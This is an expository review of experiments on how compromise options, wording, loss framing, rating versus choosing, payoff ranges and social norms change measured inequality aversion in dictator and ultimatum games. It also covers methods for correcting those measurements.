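Consumers tend to choose an option more often when it lies between two extremes, a pattern known as the compromise effect. Maus tested for this effect in bargaining games over £20 with 110 students at the University of Nottingham. He found that responders were more willing to accept a somewhat unfair offer when an extremely unfair one was possible. This could have come from how they saw the proposer's intentions, so he also ran a test where no proposer chose the offer.

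In the basic ultimatum games, the proposer could offer (16, 4), keeping the larger amount, or a fairer division, which was (12, 8) in some games and (10, 10) in others. Maus then added (18, 2), which made (16, 4) the middle option. Each responder stated in advance whether they would accept each possible offer, so he could compare the same people's responses to (16, 4) with and without the extra option.

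Adding (18, 2) made responders significantly more likely to accept (16, 4), but only when the fairer division was (12, 8). When an exactly equal split was available, Maus found no significant effect. An equal split may be such an obvious standard of fairness that an extra option can't shift it. Galeotti and colleagues (2021) had also found that compromise effects depend on whether exact equality is possible, in bargaining games where players could exchange messages and make proposals freely.

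Maus then repeated the games with a random draw in place of the proposer's decision. Responders could no longer infer the proposer's intentions from the offer, yet adding (18, 2) still made them more willing to accept (16, 4) when the fairer division was (12, 8). Reactions to intentions therefore can't fully explain the effect. A model based only on outcomes can't explain it either, just as it can't explain Sandbu's reversals, and adding a term for intentions doesn't solve the problem.

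In the games with (12, 8), some proposers also changed their behaviour, switching from that offer to the less fair (16, 4) after Maus added (18, 2). This switch did not become more common in dictator games, where the other person has no veto, so proposers may have expected responders to become more tolerant. Many dictators did choose (18, 2) when they could, but a model based on outcomes can easily explain this, because anyone with a β below 0.5 prefers (18, 2) to both of the other options.

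Dictators in this experiment behaved differently from those in List's, who became less generous when a more selfish option was added, even if they didn't use it. List's new option let dictators take money that already belonged to someone else, which is a different kind of act from giving a smaller gift, the new option in Maus's games.

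## Do wording and the way of answering change the result?

Wording can change the result a great deal, but only in some tasks. Renaming a dictator game has little effect on how much people give. But describing one of two options as the nice one can move the share who choose equality by 40 percentage points. The Fehr–Schmidt formula predicts no change in either case.

### Names and labels

In a prisoner's dilemma, two people decide at the same time whether to give up money so that the other gets more. People cooperate more when the experimenter calls it the "Community Game" rather than the "Wall Street Game". The friendlier name may make them care more about the other player, or it may just lead them to expect cooperation in return, which matters to people who cooperate only if they think the other player will.

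Dictator games can separate these explanations because the other person makes no decision for the dictator to predict. *Do the Right Thing* (Capraro and Rand, 2018) cites four studies that found no substantial framing effect in dictator games and one that found an effect (Krupka and Weber, 2013). In one of the four, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2013) ran three large experiments, changing the name of the game in all three and the labels on the dictator's actions in one. Neither change significantly affected giving.

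Wording can change how men and women divide money without changing the overall average. Chowdhury, Jeon and Saha (2017), in *Gender Differences in the Giving and Taking Variants of the Dictator Game*, described the same possible payoffs either as giving money or as taking it. Women left more for the other person when the game was about taking, and men left more when it was about giving. In a sample with equal numbers of men and women, the two effects cancelled out.

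The results differ again when the recipient is a charity. In *Charitable Giving*, Keser and Späth (2021) named either the participant or the charity as the owner of the money before the participant divided it. Charities received significantly more when they were the named owner.

### Whose money is it?

The instructions for a dictator game can suggest who owns the money even if the experimenter doesn't intend them to. Bergh and Wichardt (2022), in *Mine or ours?*, looked for instructions that researchers already used and found three versions that differed on this point. They assigned the versions at random to 276 students at Lund University in Sweden. In each version, Person A decided how much of 100 kronor (about $10) went to an anonymous Person B:

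| What the instructions said | Saw the task as dividing money | Average share given |
|---|---|---|
| A gets 100 kronor and can keep "his/her money" or give part of it | 48% | 35% |
| A gets 100 kronor and has the task of distributing it | 63% | 39% |
| A has the task of distributing 100 kronor | 70% | 52% |

The difference between the first two versions could be due to chance, but the third differs significantly from both. So the sentence saying that A gets the money seems to matter more than the choice between "give" and "distribute".

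The Fehr–Schmidt formula can't produce an average of 52%. Some participants must have given more than half, which left them with less than the other person. In the formula, no one with a positive α would do that. Giving that much fits a person who doesn't regard the money as theirs.

Bergh and Wichardt asked participants how they saw the task before asking how much they would give. They acknowledge that this order may have strengthened the effect, since a student who has just ticked "divide" may feel they should divide. Even so, the finding complicates comparisons between studies. Researchers often no longer publish their instructions for simple games, so a reader may be unable to tell whether two samples differ in generosity or just had different instructions.

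### The trade-off game

Capraro and Rand tested labels in a game where the right choice is less obvious. One person chooses between an equal option that pays three people 13 cents each and an unequal option that pays the chooser 15 cents, a second person 23 and a third 13. The equal option costs the chooser 2 cents and lowers the total from 51 to 39.

With three people, the Fehr–Schmidt formula averages the gaps. In the unequal option, the chooser is 8 behind one person and 2 ahead of the other, so the option is worth

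15 − 8α/2 − 2β/2 = 15 − 4α − β

The equal option is worth 13, so a person should choose it if 4α + β is more than 2.

In one description, everyone started with 13 cents. The chooser could "be nice", which added 2 cents to their own payoff and 10 to the second person's, or "not be nice" and change nothing. In the other description, the three people started with 15, 23 and 13 cents, and being nice meant giving up 2 cents to "restore equality". In another experiment, Capraro and Rand replaced these labels, calling the equal option either "more fair" or "less generous". These are the shares who chose equality:

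| Labels | Participants | Positive label on equality | Positive label on the larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice or not nice | 498 | 47% | 6% |
| Nice or not nice | 379 | 49% | 9% |
| Nice or not nice | 275 | 48% | 14% |
| Fair or generous | 263 | 55% | 23% |

A researcher who applied the formula to the first row would conclude that 4α + β is above 2 for either 47% or 6% of people, depending on the description.

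There are several reasons not to expect shifts this large elsewhere. Capraro and Rand deliberately told people which option was appropriate, which experimenters normally try to avoid. The "nice" descriptions also differed in the starting amounts and in which option left things as they were, so the word "nice" may not account for the whole effect. The stakes were also tiny. At Nunnari and Pozzi's average weights, 0.47 for α and 0.33 for β, 4α + β is 2.21, so an average person would value the two options within a quarter of a cent of each other. A label worth a cent or two could therefore change many choices.

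The labels changed which option people thought was morally right. Capraro and Rand asked another 369 people to judge the options without playing. When the labels described restoring equality as nice, 77% said the equal option was morally right. When they described giving as nice, 86% said the unequal option was. What other people had done mattered less than the labels. In a further experiment, participants learned that four out of five earlier players had chosen either equality or the larger total. Changing the labels still moved the share choosing equality by 54 percentage points in the first case and 37 in the second.

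### What the link with giving implies

Participants in these experiments also played a second game. In the second row of the table above, it was an ordinary dictator game over 10 cents, and they gave away these average shares:

| Description of the trade-off game | People who chose equality | People who chose the larger total |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring equality is nice | 40% | 19% |
| Giving is nice | 17% | 30% |

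People who chose equality were the more generous group under one description and the less generous group under the other. Capraro and Rand had assigned the descriptions at random, so if fixed weights determined both choices, the same kinds of people would have chosen equality under either description, and they would have been the more generous group under both or neither. Capraro and Rand conclude that generous people have a stable wish to do what they think is right, not a stable taste for equality or for a larger total.

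The first row on its own is unsurprising, because a selfish person takes the 15 cents and also gives little in the dictator game. The reversal depends on the second row, where the nice choice also paid the chooser more. Almost everyone made that choice, and only about 18 people chose equality. But the same reversal appeared in the three other experiments that paired the trade-off game with a dictator game, so it is probably not due to chance in this sample. When the second game was a prisoner's dilemma, the difference under the giving description was not significant.

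Some people may have a stable taste for equality despite the reversal. Suppose some people are envious and choose equality under any description, while many generous people choose whichever option is called nice. When restoring equality is called nice, both groups choose it, and the average gift among those who choose equality is high. When giving is called nice, only the envious people still choose equality, so that average is low. This mixture would produce the same reversal even though the envious people have a fixed α. The experiments therefore show that many generous people follow the label, but not that everyone does.

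This may also explain why labels have so little effect in dictator games. In Capraro and Rand's survey, 89% said that giving half was the right thing to do, which leaves little doubt for a new name to influence. Sentences about the recipient's situation can still change how much people give. Bergh and Wichardt cite an experiment by Brañas-Garza (2007) in which dictators gave more after the experimenter added a sentence saying that the recipient relied on them.

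### Sharing losses instead of gains

An experimenter can present the same final payoffs as the division of a gain or of a loss. In the usual loss version, each person first receives $10, and the dictator then divides a $10 loss between them. A dictator who makes the other person bear the whole loss ends with $10 and leaves the other with nothing, as does a dictator who keeps all of a $10 gain.

Theory doesn't settle which way this should move people. Losses hurt more than gains please, so dictators may try harder to protect their own money. But people may also find it worse to impose a loss than to withhold a gain. Cochard and Flage (2023), in *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, put both forces into the Fehr–Schmidt formula:

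U = θ·own − ρα·max(other − own, 0) − ρβ·max(own − other, 0)

Payoffs are now negative. The parameter θ (theta) is the extra weight on one's own losses, and ρ is the extra dislike of inequality when people share losses (Charness and Rabin use the letter differently). Dividing everything by θ gives the original formula with α and β each multiplied by ρ/θ. A researcher who ignores the frame will measure higher weights if ρ is larger than θ and lower weights if it is smaller. For example, a responder with an α of 0.5 rejects offers below 5 out of 20 in the ordinary game. In the loss version, if ρ is twice θ, the same responder rejects anything that leaves them with less than 6.67, so their measured α is 1.

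Cochard and Flage combined 33 studies with nearly 7,000 observations. In the loss games, dictators left the other person 39% of the money on average, compared with 28% in an earlier meta-analysis of ordinary dictator games. But the two figures come from different samples. Comparing the loss and gain versions within the same study is more reliable, and the differences are then smaller:

| Role | Effect of sharing a loss | Size, in standard deviations |
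|---|---|---|
| Dictators | leave more for the other person | 0.18 |
| Proposers in ultimatum games | offer more | 0.13 (p = 0.06) |
| Responders in ultimatum games | demand more | 0.39 |

The standard deviation among Bergh and Wichardt's students was about 25 percentage points. An effect of 0.18 standard deviations would therefore be between 4 and 5 points, whereas the results under their first and third instructions differed by 17 points.

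All three estimates point to a ρ larger than θ, although the one for proposers just misses significance. Cochard and Flage suggest that responders react more strongly because they face disadvantageous inequality, which people usually dislike more. Responders may also find a proposer who passes on a loss more insulting than one who keeps a gain. In that case, their higher demands would reflect retaliation as well as α.

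Some of the studies used real losses other than money, such as waiting time or electric shocks. Dictators shared these about as evenly as they shared losses of money. Sharing pain changes the payoffs as well as their description, but Cochard and Flage report that their main results also hold when they exclude the non-monetary studies.

### Rating one allocation or choosing between two

People can reverse their preference between two allocations when they judge each one alone instead of choosing between them. Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) showed this with hypothetical disputes. In one, a person could receive $600 while the other party received $800, or both could receive $500. People tended to rate the equal outcome as more acceptable when they saw the outcomes separately, but most chose the $600 when they saw both.

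Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the unequal outcome (600, 800) is worth 600 − 200α and the equal one 500. The ratings imply an α above 0.5 and the choices an α below 0.5. When someone sees only the unequal outcome, the other person's $800 is the obvious comparison for their own $600. Seeing both outcomes also shows them that equality would cost them $100.

Diaz and colleagues used satisfaction ratings to measure α and β. If people focus more on the gap between payoffs when they rate an outcome than when they choose one, these ratings may exaggerate how much they would give up to avoid the gap.

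Beranek, Cubitt and Gächter tested whether the same people are inequality averse in both their ratings and their choices. Their participants came from a British university, a Turkish university and Amazon Mechanical Turk. As in Loewenstein and colleagues' 1989 study, the ratings mostly showed a stronger dislike of being behind than of being ahead. The choices often showed the opposite, with β larger than α. In most groups, stated and revealed aversion had a weak positive correlation.

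Ratings and choices may still measure related things, because random error in either measure would weaken the correlation. The α from choices also came from a task modelled on Blanco and colleagues' ultimatum game, where retaliation affects the answer. But with such a weak correlation, a researcher can't safely use a person's ratings to predict how much they would pay for equality.

### Impartial judges

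The way a distribution is described can affect even the choices of spectators, who have no money at stake. In *Biases in choices about fairness*, Michaelson (2015) asked people in New York City parks to award imaginary scholarships among 100 students. They could give $2,500 each to 33 students or $2,400 each to 34 students, with nothing for the rest. Of the 96 people who answered this version, 78% chose to help 34 students.

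A separate group of 96 got the same choice in two stages. In the first stage, 66 students were eliminated and received nothing. The judge then chose between $2,500 for 33 of the remaining 34 students and $2,400 for all 34. The final distributions were the same as before, but 91% chose to help all 34. Michaelson reports a p-value of 0.0011 for this difference. A standard comparison of the two groups gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is much weaker evidence.

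Under the power mean, a judge with p between 0 and about 0.73 prefers to help 34 students, and one with a higher p prefers to help 33. Splitting the choice into stages doesn't change either judge's preference, even if they forget about the 66 students already eliminated, because those students receive nothing under both options. A judge who cares only about the worst-off student is indifferent in the first version, where someone gets nothing either way, but strictly prefers helping all 34 in the second version if they forget about the 66. So some people may have kept the same view of fairness but applied it to a smaller group.

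Changing the size of the prizes moved Michaelson's judges further than changing the description. When choosing between $10 for seven students and 70 cents for everyone, 36% chose equality, compared with 61% when the prizes were a hundred times larger. Because the payoffs changed, this isn't a framing effect, but it conflicts with the power mean, which ranks options the same way at any scale. It fits the increasing inequality aversion that Echenique and colleagues describe, although Michaelson also changed the form of the prizes slightly, and no one received any of them.

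### Judging one's own share

Perceived fairness also depends on what people know about everyone else's share. Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, asked 150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten goods. The goods were worth different amounts to different pirates. Each participant judged ten divisions from the position of one pirate, so they were assessing their own share and were not impartial.

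Hosseini and colleagues found that participants judged their share fair more often when they could see what the other pirates had received than when they saw only their own goods. They judged it fair less often when they also learned how much the goods were worth to the others. They were more satisfied when asked whether the share was acceptable than when they could swap it for another pirate's.

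The question also affected which standard of fairness seemed to matter. A division is proportional if each of the four people gets at least a quarter of what all the goods are worth to them. It is envy-free if no one would rather have someone else's share, which is a stricter condition here. Participants judged envy-free divisions fairer than merely proportional ones when they could swap shares, but there was no significant difference when they only said whether their share was acceptable.

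However, people may accept their share as fair and still want to swap it for a better one. Hosseini and colleagues found that self-interest was the main motive for swapping. Their statistical tests also treated each participant's ten answers as if they came from different people, so the reported significance levels overstate how certain the differences are.

### Which presentation effects are large?

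The largest effects come from telling people which option is right when they would otherwise be unsure, as in the trade-off game. Wording that changes whose money it seems to be also has a sizeable effect in dictator games. The game's name has almost no effect. Describing the money as a loss changes what dictators give only slightly, but it has more influence on responders who judge offers. The one direct test of wording on impartial judges suggests a moderate effect, but their choices were hypothetical.

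The effect of replacing choices with ratings is harder to place on the same scale, because choices and ratings come in different units. But the change can reverse the order of two allocations and whether α or β is larger. For a researcher who wants to know how much people would pay for equality, these reversals are a more serious problem than a shift of a few percentage points in the average gift.

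## Why do these effects arise, and how can a measurement correct for them?

These effects have at least four possible causes. People make random errors, which become a bias when the choices are in a list with a first and a last row. The spread of the payoffs on offer may change how much each payoff counts. The options or the wording may change which action seems appropriate. People may also have no settled fairness weight until a researcher asks for one. The right correction depends on the cause, because a method that removes errors could also remove a real change in what people think is fair.

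### Errors on a list with two ends

Suppose a list covers values of β from 0 to 1. Someone with a β of 0.1 answers carefully 80% of the time and otherwise switches at a random row. The random answers average 0.5, so their recorded β averages 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. On a list that covers only 0 to 0.5, the random answers average 0.25 and the recorded β averages 0.13. The person's measured weight changes with the list's range, as it did in He and Wu's experiment, even though their preference stays the same.

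The bias arises because someone whose true value is near one end of a list has more room to err towards the other end. On the longer list, a person with a true β of 0.9 would have an average measured β of 0.82, while the measurement would be unbiased for a person with a true β of 0.5.

If people are careless about where they switch, as in this example, their choices will also change in the rows that a long and a short list share. If they instead decide each row separately and sometimes slip, their choices in the shared rows should stay the same, and only the recorded weights will change. In both cases, the effect should be smallest among people who give the same answers when asked twice.

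Jack, McDermott and Sautmann (2022), in *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, treat switching several times or never switching as a sign of high error rates on such lists. But random error is a poor explanation for large wording effects, such as those of Capraro and Rand's labels, because mistakes should be about equally common under either label.

### Weights that depend on the range of payoffs

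Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2019), in *A Model of Relative Thinking*, propose that a fixed difference counts for less when the options cover a wider range. A salary difference of $5,000 seems larger among jobs that pay between $108,000 and $113,000 than among jobs that pay between $68,000 and $153,000. Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice*, assume instead that people concentrate on whatever differs most between the options, so a wider range makes a payoff count for more.

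Kőszegi and Szeidl suggest treating different people's utilities as separate attributes in social choices. For a chooser who is ahead, both models then have the form

weighted utility = w₁·(1 − β)·own + w₂·β·other

where w₁ depends on the range of the first part, (1 − β)·own, across all the options, and w₂ depends on the range of the second part, β·other.

Suppose someone with a β of 0.375 can choose (40, 10) or (34, 20). Moving to the second option lowers their own payoff by 6 and raises the other person's by 10. In utility, the loss is 0.625 × 6 = 3.75 and the gain is 0.375 × 10 = 3.75, so they are indifferent. Because the two ranges are equal, their weights are equal, and neither model changes this indifference.

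Now add (40, 0). The chooser's own payoff still runs from 34 to 40, but the other person's now runs from 0 to 20 instead of 10 to 20, so its range has doubled. If the weight falls with the square root of the range, as relative thinking allows, w₂ shrinks by a factor of 1.41. A gain of 10 for the other person now counts as much as 4.2 of the chooser's own money, instead of 6. If the weight rises with the square root, as focusing allows, the same gain counts as much as 8.5. A researcher who ignores the range would calculate these values of β:

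| Options | Relative thinking | Focusing |
|---|---|---|
| (40, 10) and (34, 20) | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| The same, plus (40, 0) | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The square root is only an example, and the result also depends on what counts as an attribute. If people think in terms of their own payoff and the gap, the figures in the second row become 0.29 and 0.48.

The example needs a third option because range weights never change a choice between two options considered alone, as Somerville (2022) proves in the supplement to *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*. With only two options, the range of each attribute is the difference between them, and in both models a larger difference still has a larger total effect. Range weights can therefore distort a choice list only if people compare options across rows.

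If people compare across rows, relative thinking and focusing make opposite predictions about Blanco and colleagues' list. Starting the list at (10, 10) instead of (0, 0) halves the range of the chooser's own payoff and leaves the other person's range at 20. For someone whose true β is 0.35, with the square-root weights, this change lowers the measured β from 0.42 to 0.34 under relative thinking and raises it from 0.28 to 0.36 under focusing. The shorter list covers lower values of β, so relative thinking moves the weight in the direction that He and Wu found. Truncation and careless switching also move it in that direction, so He and Wu's result is mainly evidence against focusing.

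### Which way does the range push?

Somerville tested both models by offering people a better and a cheaper version of various products, such as boxes of 300 or 100 chocolate truffles, at different prices. Price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases, as relative thinking predicts. When the large box costs far more than anyone would pay, the price of the small box seems minor by comparison. The average participant would pay about 17% more for a product after Somerville added a seemingly irrelevant option.

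In *Differences Attract*, Andersson, Ingebretsen Carlson and Wengström found evidence for focusing. Participants were more likely to choose an option after the researchers added alternatives that increased the largest difference between the available options in that option's strongest attribute.

Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested whether the direction depends on how complicated the choice is. They asked 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts stayed fixed, one paying £2.20 for 9 counting tasks and the other £2.70 for 12. The other two widened either the range of pay or the range of work. These are the shares who preferred the lighter of the fixed contracts, including those in a follow-up experiment with about 800 people under time pressure:

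| Contracts | Wide range of work | Wide range of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and one kind of task | 48.1% | 47.3% |
| Pay and three kinds of task | 43.4% | 30.5% |
| Pay and one kind of task, under time pressure | 59.1% | 49.6% |

The range of pay made no clear difference for the simple contracts. With more kinds of task, or with time pressure, pay counted for more when its range was wide, as focusing predicts. In an earlier experiment much like the one in the first row, Bushong and colleagues found an effect of about 11 percentage points in the direction of relative thinking. Bondi and colleagues could not identify why their result differed.

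None of these experiments involved another person's payoff. If their results also apply to choices that do, focusing should be more likely when someone divides money among several people than when there is only one recipient. The same change in range could then move the two measured weights in different directions.

Range weights can't explain the whole pattern in fairness experiments. They can't explain the effects of wording, because wording leaves every range unchanged. When List let dictators take $1, the ranges of both people's payoffs grew equally, from $5 to $6, so neither model gives much reason to expect a fall in giving.

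### Divisive normalisation

Neurons can fire only so fast, and the brain often copes with this limit by representing a quantity relative to others. Webb, Glimcher and Louie apply this idea, called divisive normalisation, to choice in *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*. Its simplest form divides each option's value by the sum of all the options' values.

When each value is divided by the sum of all the values, two options worth 10 and 8 become 0.56 and 0.44, a difference of 0.11. With a third option worth 6, they become 0.42 and 0.33, and the difference shrinks to 0.08. If the noise in the comparison stays the same, people pick the better option less reliably. In the largest choice sets that Webb and colleagues tested, the probability of choosing the best option fell by up to 20%.

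Adding an option would therefore make a person's choices noisier, and could bias the estimate of their β if the researcher assumes constant noise. It would not reverse a preference for (13, 13) over (20, 0), because dividing both values by the same number keeps their order. *Pairwise Attribute Normalization* (Landry and Webb, 2019) extends the idea to options with several attributes, where the order can change when each attribute is normalised separately.

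Daviet and Webb (2019) compared this kind of account with range weighting in *A Test of Attribute Normalization vis a Double Decoy Effect*. They added a decoy, an option designed to make another look better or worse, inside the range that the existing options already covered. Under range weighting, this should not change the weights, but the extra decoy significantly reduced the relative share of people choosing the target option.

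### Norms that change with the options

A new option can also change what people consider acceptable. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured this by asking 199 people who never played the dictator game to rate every action in it from "very socially inappropriate" (−1) to "very socially appropriate" (1). Krupka and Weber drew one action at random and paid each person whose rating of it matched the most common one in their session, so raters had a reason to report the shared view rather than their own.

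One group rated a game where the dictator starts with $10 and can give. Another rated a game where both people start with $5 and the dictator can give or take. The final payoffs are the same:

| Final payoffs (dictator, other) | Rating when the dictator starts with $10 | Rating when both start with $5 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| (8, 2) | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| (6, 4) | 0.14 | −0.09 |
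| (5, 5) | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Krupka and Weber assume that people care about money and about doing what others consider appropriate:

U = b·own + c·rating

where b and c are the weights on the two concerns. In the second game, keeping $6 to $9 looks worse relative to an equal split, so the formula predicts more equal splits. It also predicts that dictators who do take will more often take everything, since taking a little is already frowned upon.

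Both predictions held among 106 other students who played for real money. Leaving aside the few who left the other person more than $5, 17% chose equality when the dictator started with the money, and 37% when both people started with $5. Among those who kept more than half, 40% left the other person nothing in the first version and 52% in the second. Krupka and Weber estimate that dictators would give up $5.66 to do something "very appropriate" instead of something "very inappropriate".

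The same approach helps explain why giving fell in List's experiment. People rated giving nothing at −0.75 in the ordinary game and at −0.26 when the dictator could have taken $1. Under the weights Krupka and Weber estimated from List's data, that change is worth about 65 cents to a dictator who gives nothing.

They also collected ratings for a game by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber in which dictators could leave with $10 before the other person learned about the game. That option cut sharing by about half, even though it led to the same payoffs as giving nothing. People rated leaving at −0.07 and staying but keeping everything at −0.82.

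Nearly everyone rated the equal split as appropriate, but most dictators chose something else, which suggests that the ratings do not just reflect what people expect dictators to do. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, also found that the ratings did not depend on whether the raters were dictators, recipients or uninvolved.

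The weights are less stable than the ratings. In List's game, where the dictator divided $5, dictators would pay only $2.67 for the same improvement in appropriateness. Weights from the $10 games predict too much generosity in List's game. Krupka and Weber also tested only variants of the dictator game, where nobody has to guess what the other person will do.

### Preferences formed during the task

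All these accounts assume that people have something stable before they choose, whether a β or a concern for norms. But Webb and colleagues note a long line of research suggesting that people typically construct their preferences as they choose. Someone who has never thought about choosing between (20, 0) and (13, 13) may use the first pair they see, or the middle of the list, to decide how much it is reasonable to sacrifice.

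Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked people whether they would buy an ordinary product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The irrelevant number influenced the maximum they stated.

The first figure people see can shift their answers even when the question is about something that matters to them, such as their health. In *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, Burone and Leitner (2025) asked 1,494 people in Spain whether they would prefer their current life or one with perfect health and 12.5%, 25% or 50% less consumption, with the percentage chosen at random. After a second question of this kind, people stated how much consumption they would give up. Across the models, raising the first figure by 10 units raised the final answer by about 3 to 4 units.

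This result doesn't prove that people have no preferences about health, because someone with a real but vague view might start from the suggested figure and adjust too little. The stronger claim, that no true weight exists, is hard to test because a researcher can learn about a weight only by asking questions.

### Separating the explanations

An experiment with three parts could separate all the accounts, which no single comparison can do. People would rank four options, as in Bondi and colleagues' study. The researcher would then draw two of the options at random and pay out the one the person ranked higher, so that people do best by ranking honestly.

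Two of the options are always (40, 10) and (34, 20), with the chooser's payoff listed first. The narrow version adds (40, 20) and (34, 10), and the wide version adds (40, 30) and (34, 0). Anyone who prefers more money for both people ranks one added option first and the other last, so the test is how they order the two options that appear in both versions. The chooser's payoffs range from 34 to 40 in both versions, while the other person's range from 10 to 20 in the narrow version and from 0 to 30 in the wide version.

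In the second part, the payoffs stay the same but the starting amounts change. Some people start at (40, 10) and can give, while others start at (34, 20) and can take. A separate group rates how appropriate each action is in every version. In the third part, everyone returns a week later and ranks options with slightly different amounts. Half of them get the range they didn't see before.

| Explanation | Wider range for the other person | Starting amounts that make (40, 10) an act of taking | A week later |
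|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on a bounded list | little change | little change | only the current version matters |
| Relative thinking | fewer people prefer (34, 20) | no change | only the current version matters |
| Focusing | more people prefer (34, 20) | no change | only the current version matters |
| Social norms | whatever change the ratings predict | whatever change the ratings predict | only the current version matters |
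| Constructed preferences | no firm prediction | no firm prediction | the first version still affects the answers |

Several explanations could be true at once, and the effects of relative thinking and focusing could cancel each other out. People might also repeat their first answers from memory to seem consistent, which would look like a constructed preference.

### Is the shift a mistake?

On the error account, the shift is a mistake by definition, and it is also a mistake under both range theories. Kőszegi and Szeidl assume that a person's welfare depends on utility without the focus weights, and Bushong and colleagues hold that the range may affect choices without affecting how good the outcomes feel. If they are right, a researcher should try to recover the undistorted β.

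On the norm account, a dictator who gives less when taking is possible isn't making a mistake. They value behaving appropriately, and the option to take has changed what is appropriate. A single β that averages out the norm's effect would then not describe anyone's values. A researcher might still want to exclude the norm, for example to measure how people feel about the outcomes alone, but that is a choice about what to measure. People may also follow norms partly because they fear disapproval, and those who act from fear may not endorse the resulting choice.

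If people construct preferences on the spot, they have no existing fairness weight to misreport. Their answers may still be worth having, especially if they had time to think about them, but the researcher has helped to create them.

### Randomising the list and reversing the question

The simplest correction is to randomly assign people lists with different ranges or row orders. Comparing the groups shows how large the effect is, and the result no longer depends entirely on one list. This works best if the effects come from errors or a pull towards the middle. It doesn't correct any individual's weight, since each person still answered a particular list. The average also won't match the true β unless the biases cancel, so if every list covers mostly high values, the average will be too high.

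A researcher can also measure the same trade-off with two lists, one that varies the equal split and one that varies the unequal split, and average the results. The first could be Blanco and colleagues' list, which compares (20, 0) with a rising (x, x). The second could compare (13, 13) with a (y, 0) that rises from (13, 0) to (23, 0). Someone with a β of 0.35 should switch at x = 13 and y = 20. If their answers shift by 1 toward the middle of each list, they switch at 12 and 19 instead, which gives a β of 0.40 on the first list and 0.32 on the second. The average is 0.36, close to the true value of 0.35.

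The errors cancel only if the middle of the second list is below 20. If y ran from 13 to 33, the pull would raise the answer to 21 and β to 0.38, and both estimates would be too high. This method assumes that the errors are similar in size and opposite in direction. If one version feels like giving and the other like taking, the difference could reflect norms, and averaging would mix two situations that people judge differently.

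Researchers can address range weighting more directly by showing each person only one pair of options. Neither range theory then predicts any distortion, provided that people don't bring other options to mind. But with this design, researchers can estimate only the distribution of β across a population, not individual weights.

### Estimating the bias together with the preference

Researchers who randomise can go further and estimate the bias in the same model as the preference. Jack and colleagues combine randomised lists with a model in which each person has their own underlying valuation, drawn from a distribution across the population. Applied to β, a simple version would have person i choose the equal pair when

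βᵢ + order effect + error > the β at which that row is a tie

Random assignment lets researchers separate the order effect from real differences between people. In a choice experiment in South Africa, Jack and colleagues found significant order effects that would have distorted the conclusions if left uncorrected. Their method also gives more accurate standard errors, because it allows for response error.

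Starting points allow a similar correction. Suppose a stated weight is a mixture of the true weight and the starting point:

stated = (1 − k)·true + k·start

With k = 0.3, about the strength of the pull that Burone and Leitner found for health, two people who both state a β of 0.40 could have quite different preferences. The true β would be 0.49 for a person who started at 0.2 and 0.31 for one who started at 0.6.

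The influence of figures in follow-up questions is harder to estimate because those figures depend on earlier answers. A person who would give up a lot accepts the first figure and then sees a higher one, so higher follow-up figures are correlated with higher valuations even if they don't influence them. Burone and Leitner used a statistical technique to separate this correlation from any actual influence and found no significant effect of the second figure. Adaptive measures of β have the same problem at every step.

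These models assume that a true weight exists and that the bias has a known form, usually the same for everyone. Burone and Leitner doubt the first assumption. They point out that answering earlier questions may change people's later answers, so it isn't clear which version of the survey should count as unbiased. A model can predict how someone would have answered from a different starting point, but it can't show that any answer is the true one.

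### Answers beyond the end of the list

A Tobit model, or a similar method for truncated answers, fits a distribution to the whole sample. If a list stops at a β of 0.5, then for people whose β is past the end of the list, the model uses the probability that β is above 0.5 instead of treating it as exactly 0.5.

Suppose β follows a normal distribution with an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.20. About 31% of people are above 0.5, and recording them all at 0.5 lowers the average to 0.36. The Tobit model recovers 0.40 if the distribution really is normal.

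Modelling the truncation requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution where there are no data to check it. The eight people in Blanco and colleagues' sample who rejected every offer below 10 might have an α of 5 or of 50, and the estimated average would depend heavily on which the model assumes. The median is safer when fewer than half of the answers lie beyond the end of the list. If a shorter list changes how people choose in the remaining rows, as it did with Holt and Laury's lotteries, modelling the truncation doesn't correct for that change.

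### Reporting an interval across designs

A researcher can also measure the weight in several reasonable ways and report the lowest and highest results. This doesn't require a theory of why the results differ. But the interval covers only the designs that the researcher tried, and adding an extreme one can make it as wide as the researcher likes. A larger sample narrows a confidence interval, but it doesn't remove the differences between designs that this interval reflects.

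Burone and Leitner apply a related idea when they compare how well off people are. They estimate what each person would have answered from each starting point, and one of their rules ranks two people only if their order is the same from every starting point. Changing the starting point reversed few rankings overall, but noticeably more among people with similar consumption.

Under this rule, someone whose β ranges from 0.30 to 0.40 across designs would count as less averse to being ahead than someone whose β ranges from 0.55 to 0.60. A third person with a range of 0.35 to 0.50 could not be ranked against the first, because their ranges overlap. If norms cause the spread, the rule discards information, because each end of the range may be right for its own setting. It is then more useful to report a separate weight for each setting, along with ratings of what people there consider appropriate.

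## Do the measures hold across tasks and time, and predict behaviour outside the laboratory?

Across two decades of studies, people on average dislike both having less than others and having more, but the measured weight on each depends heavily on the task. These weights also predict how people vote and donate, though usually too weakly to predict what any one person will do.

### The average across studies

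Nunnari and Pozzi based their weighted averages, 0.467 for α and 0.331 for β, on 289 estimates from 40 articles. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), reported an average α of 0.426 from 85 estimates, so the average α changed little when the number of estimates more than tripled.

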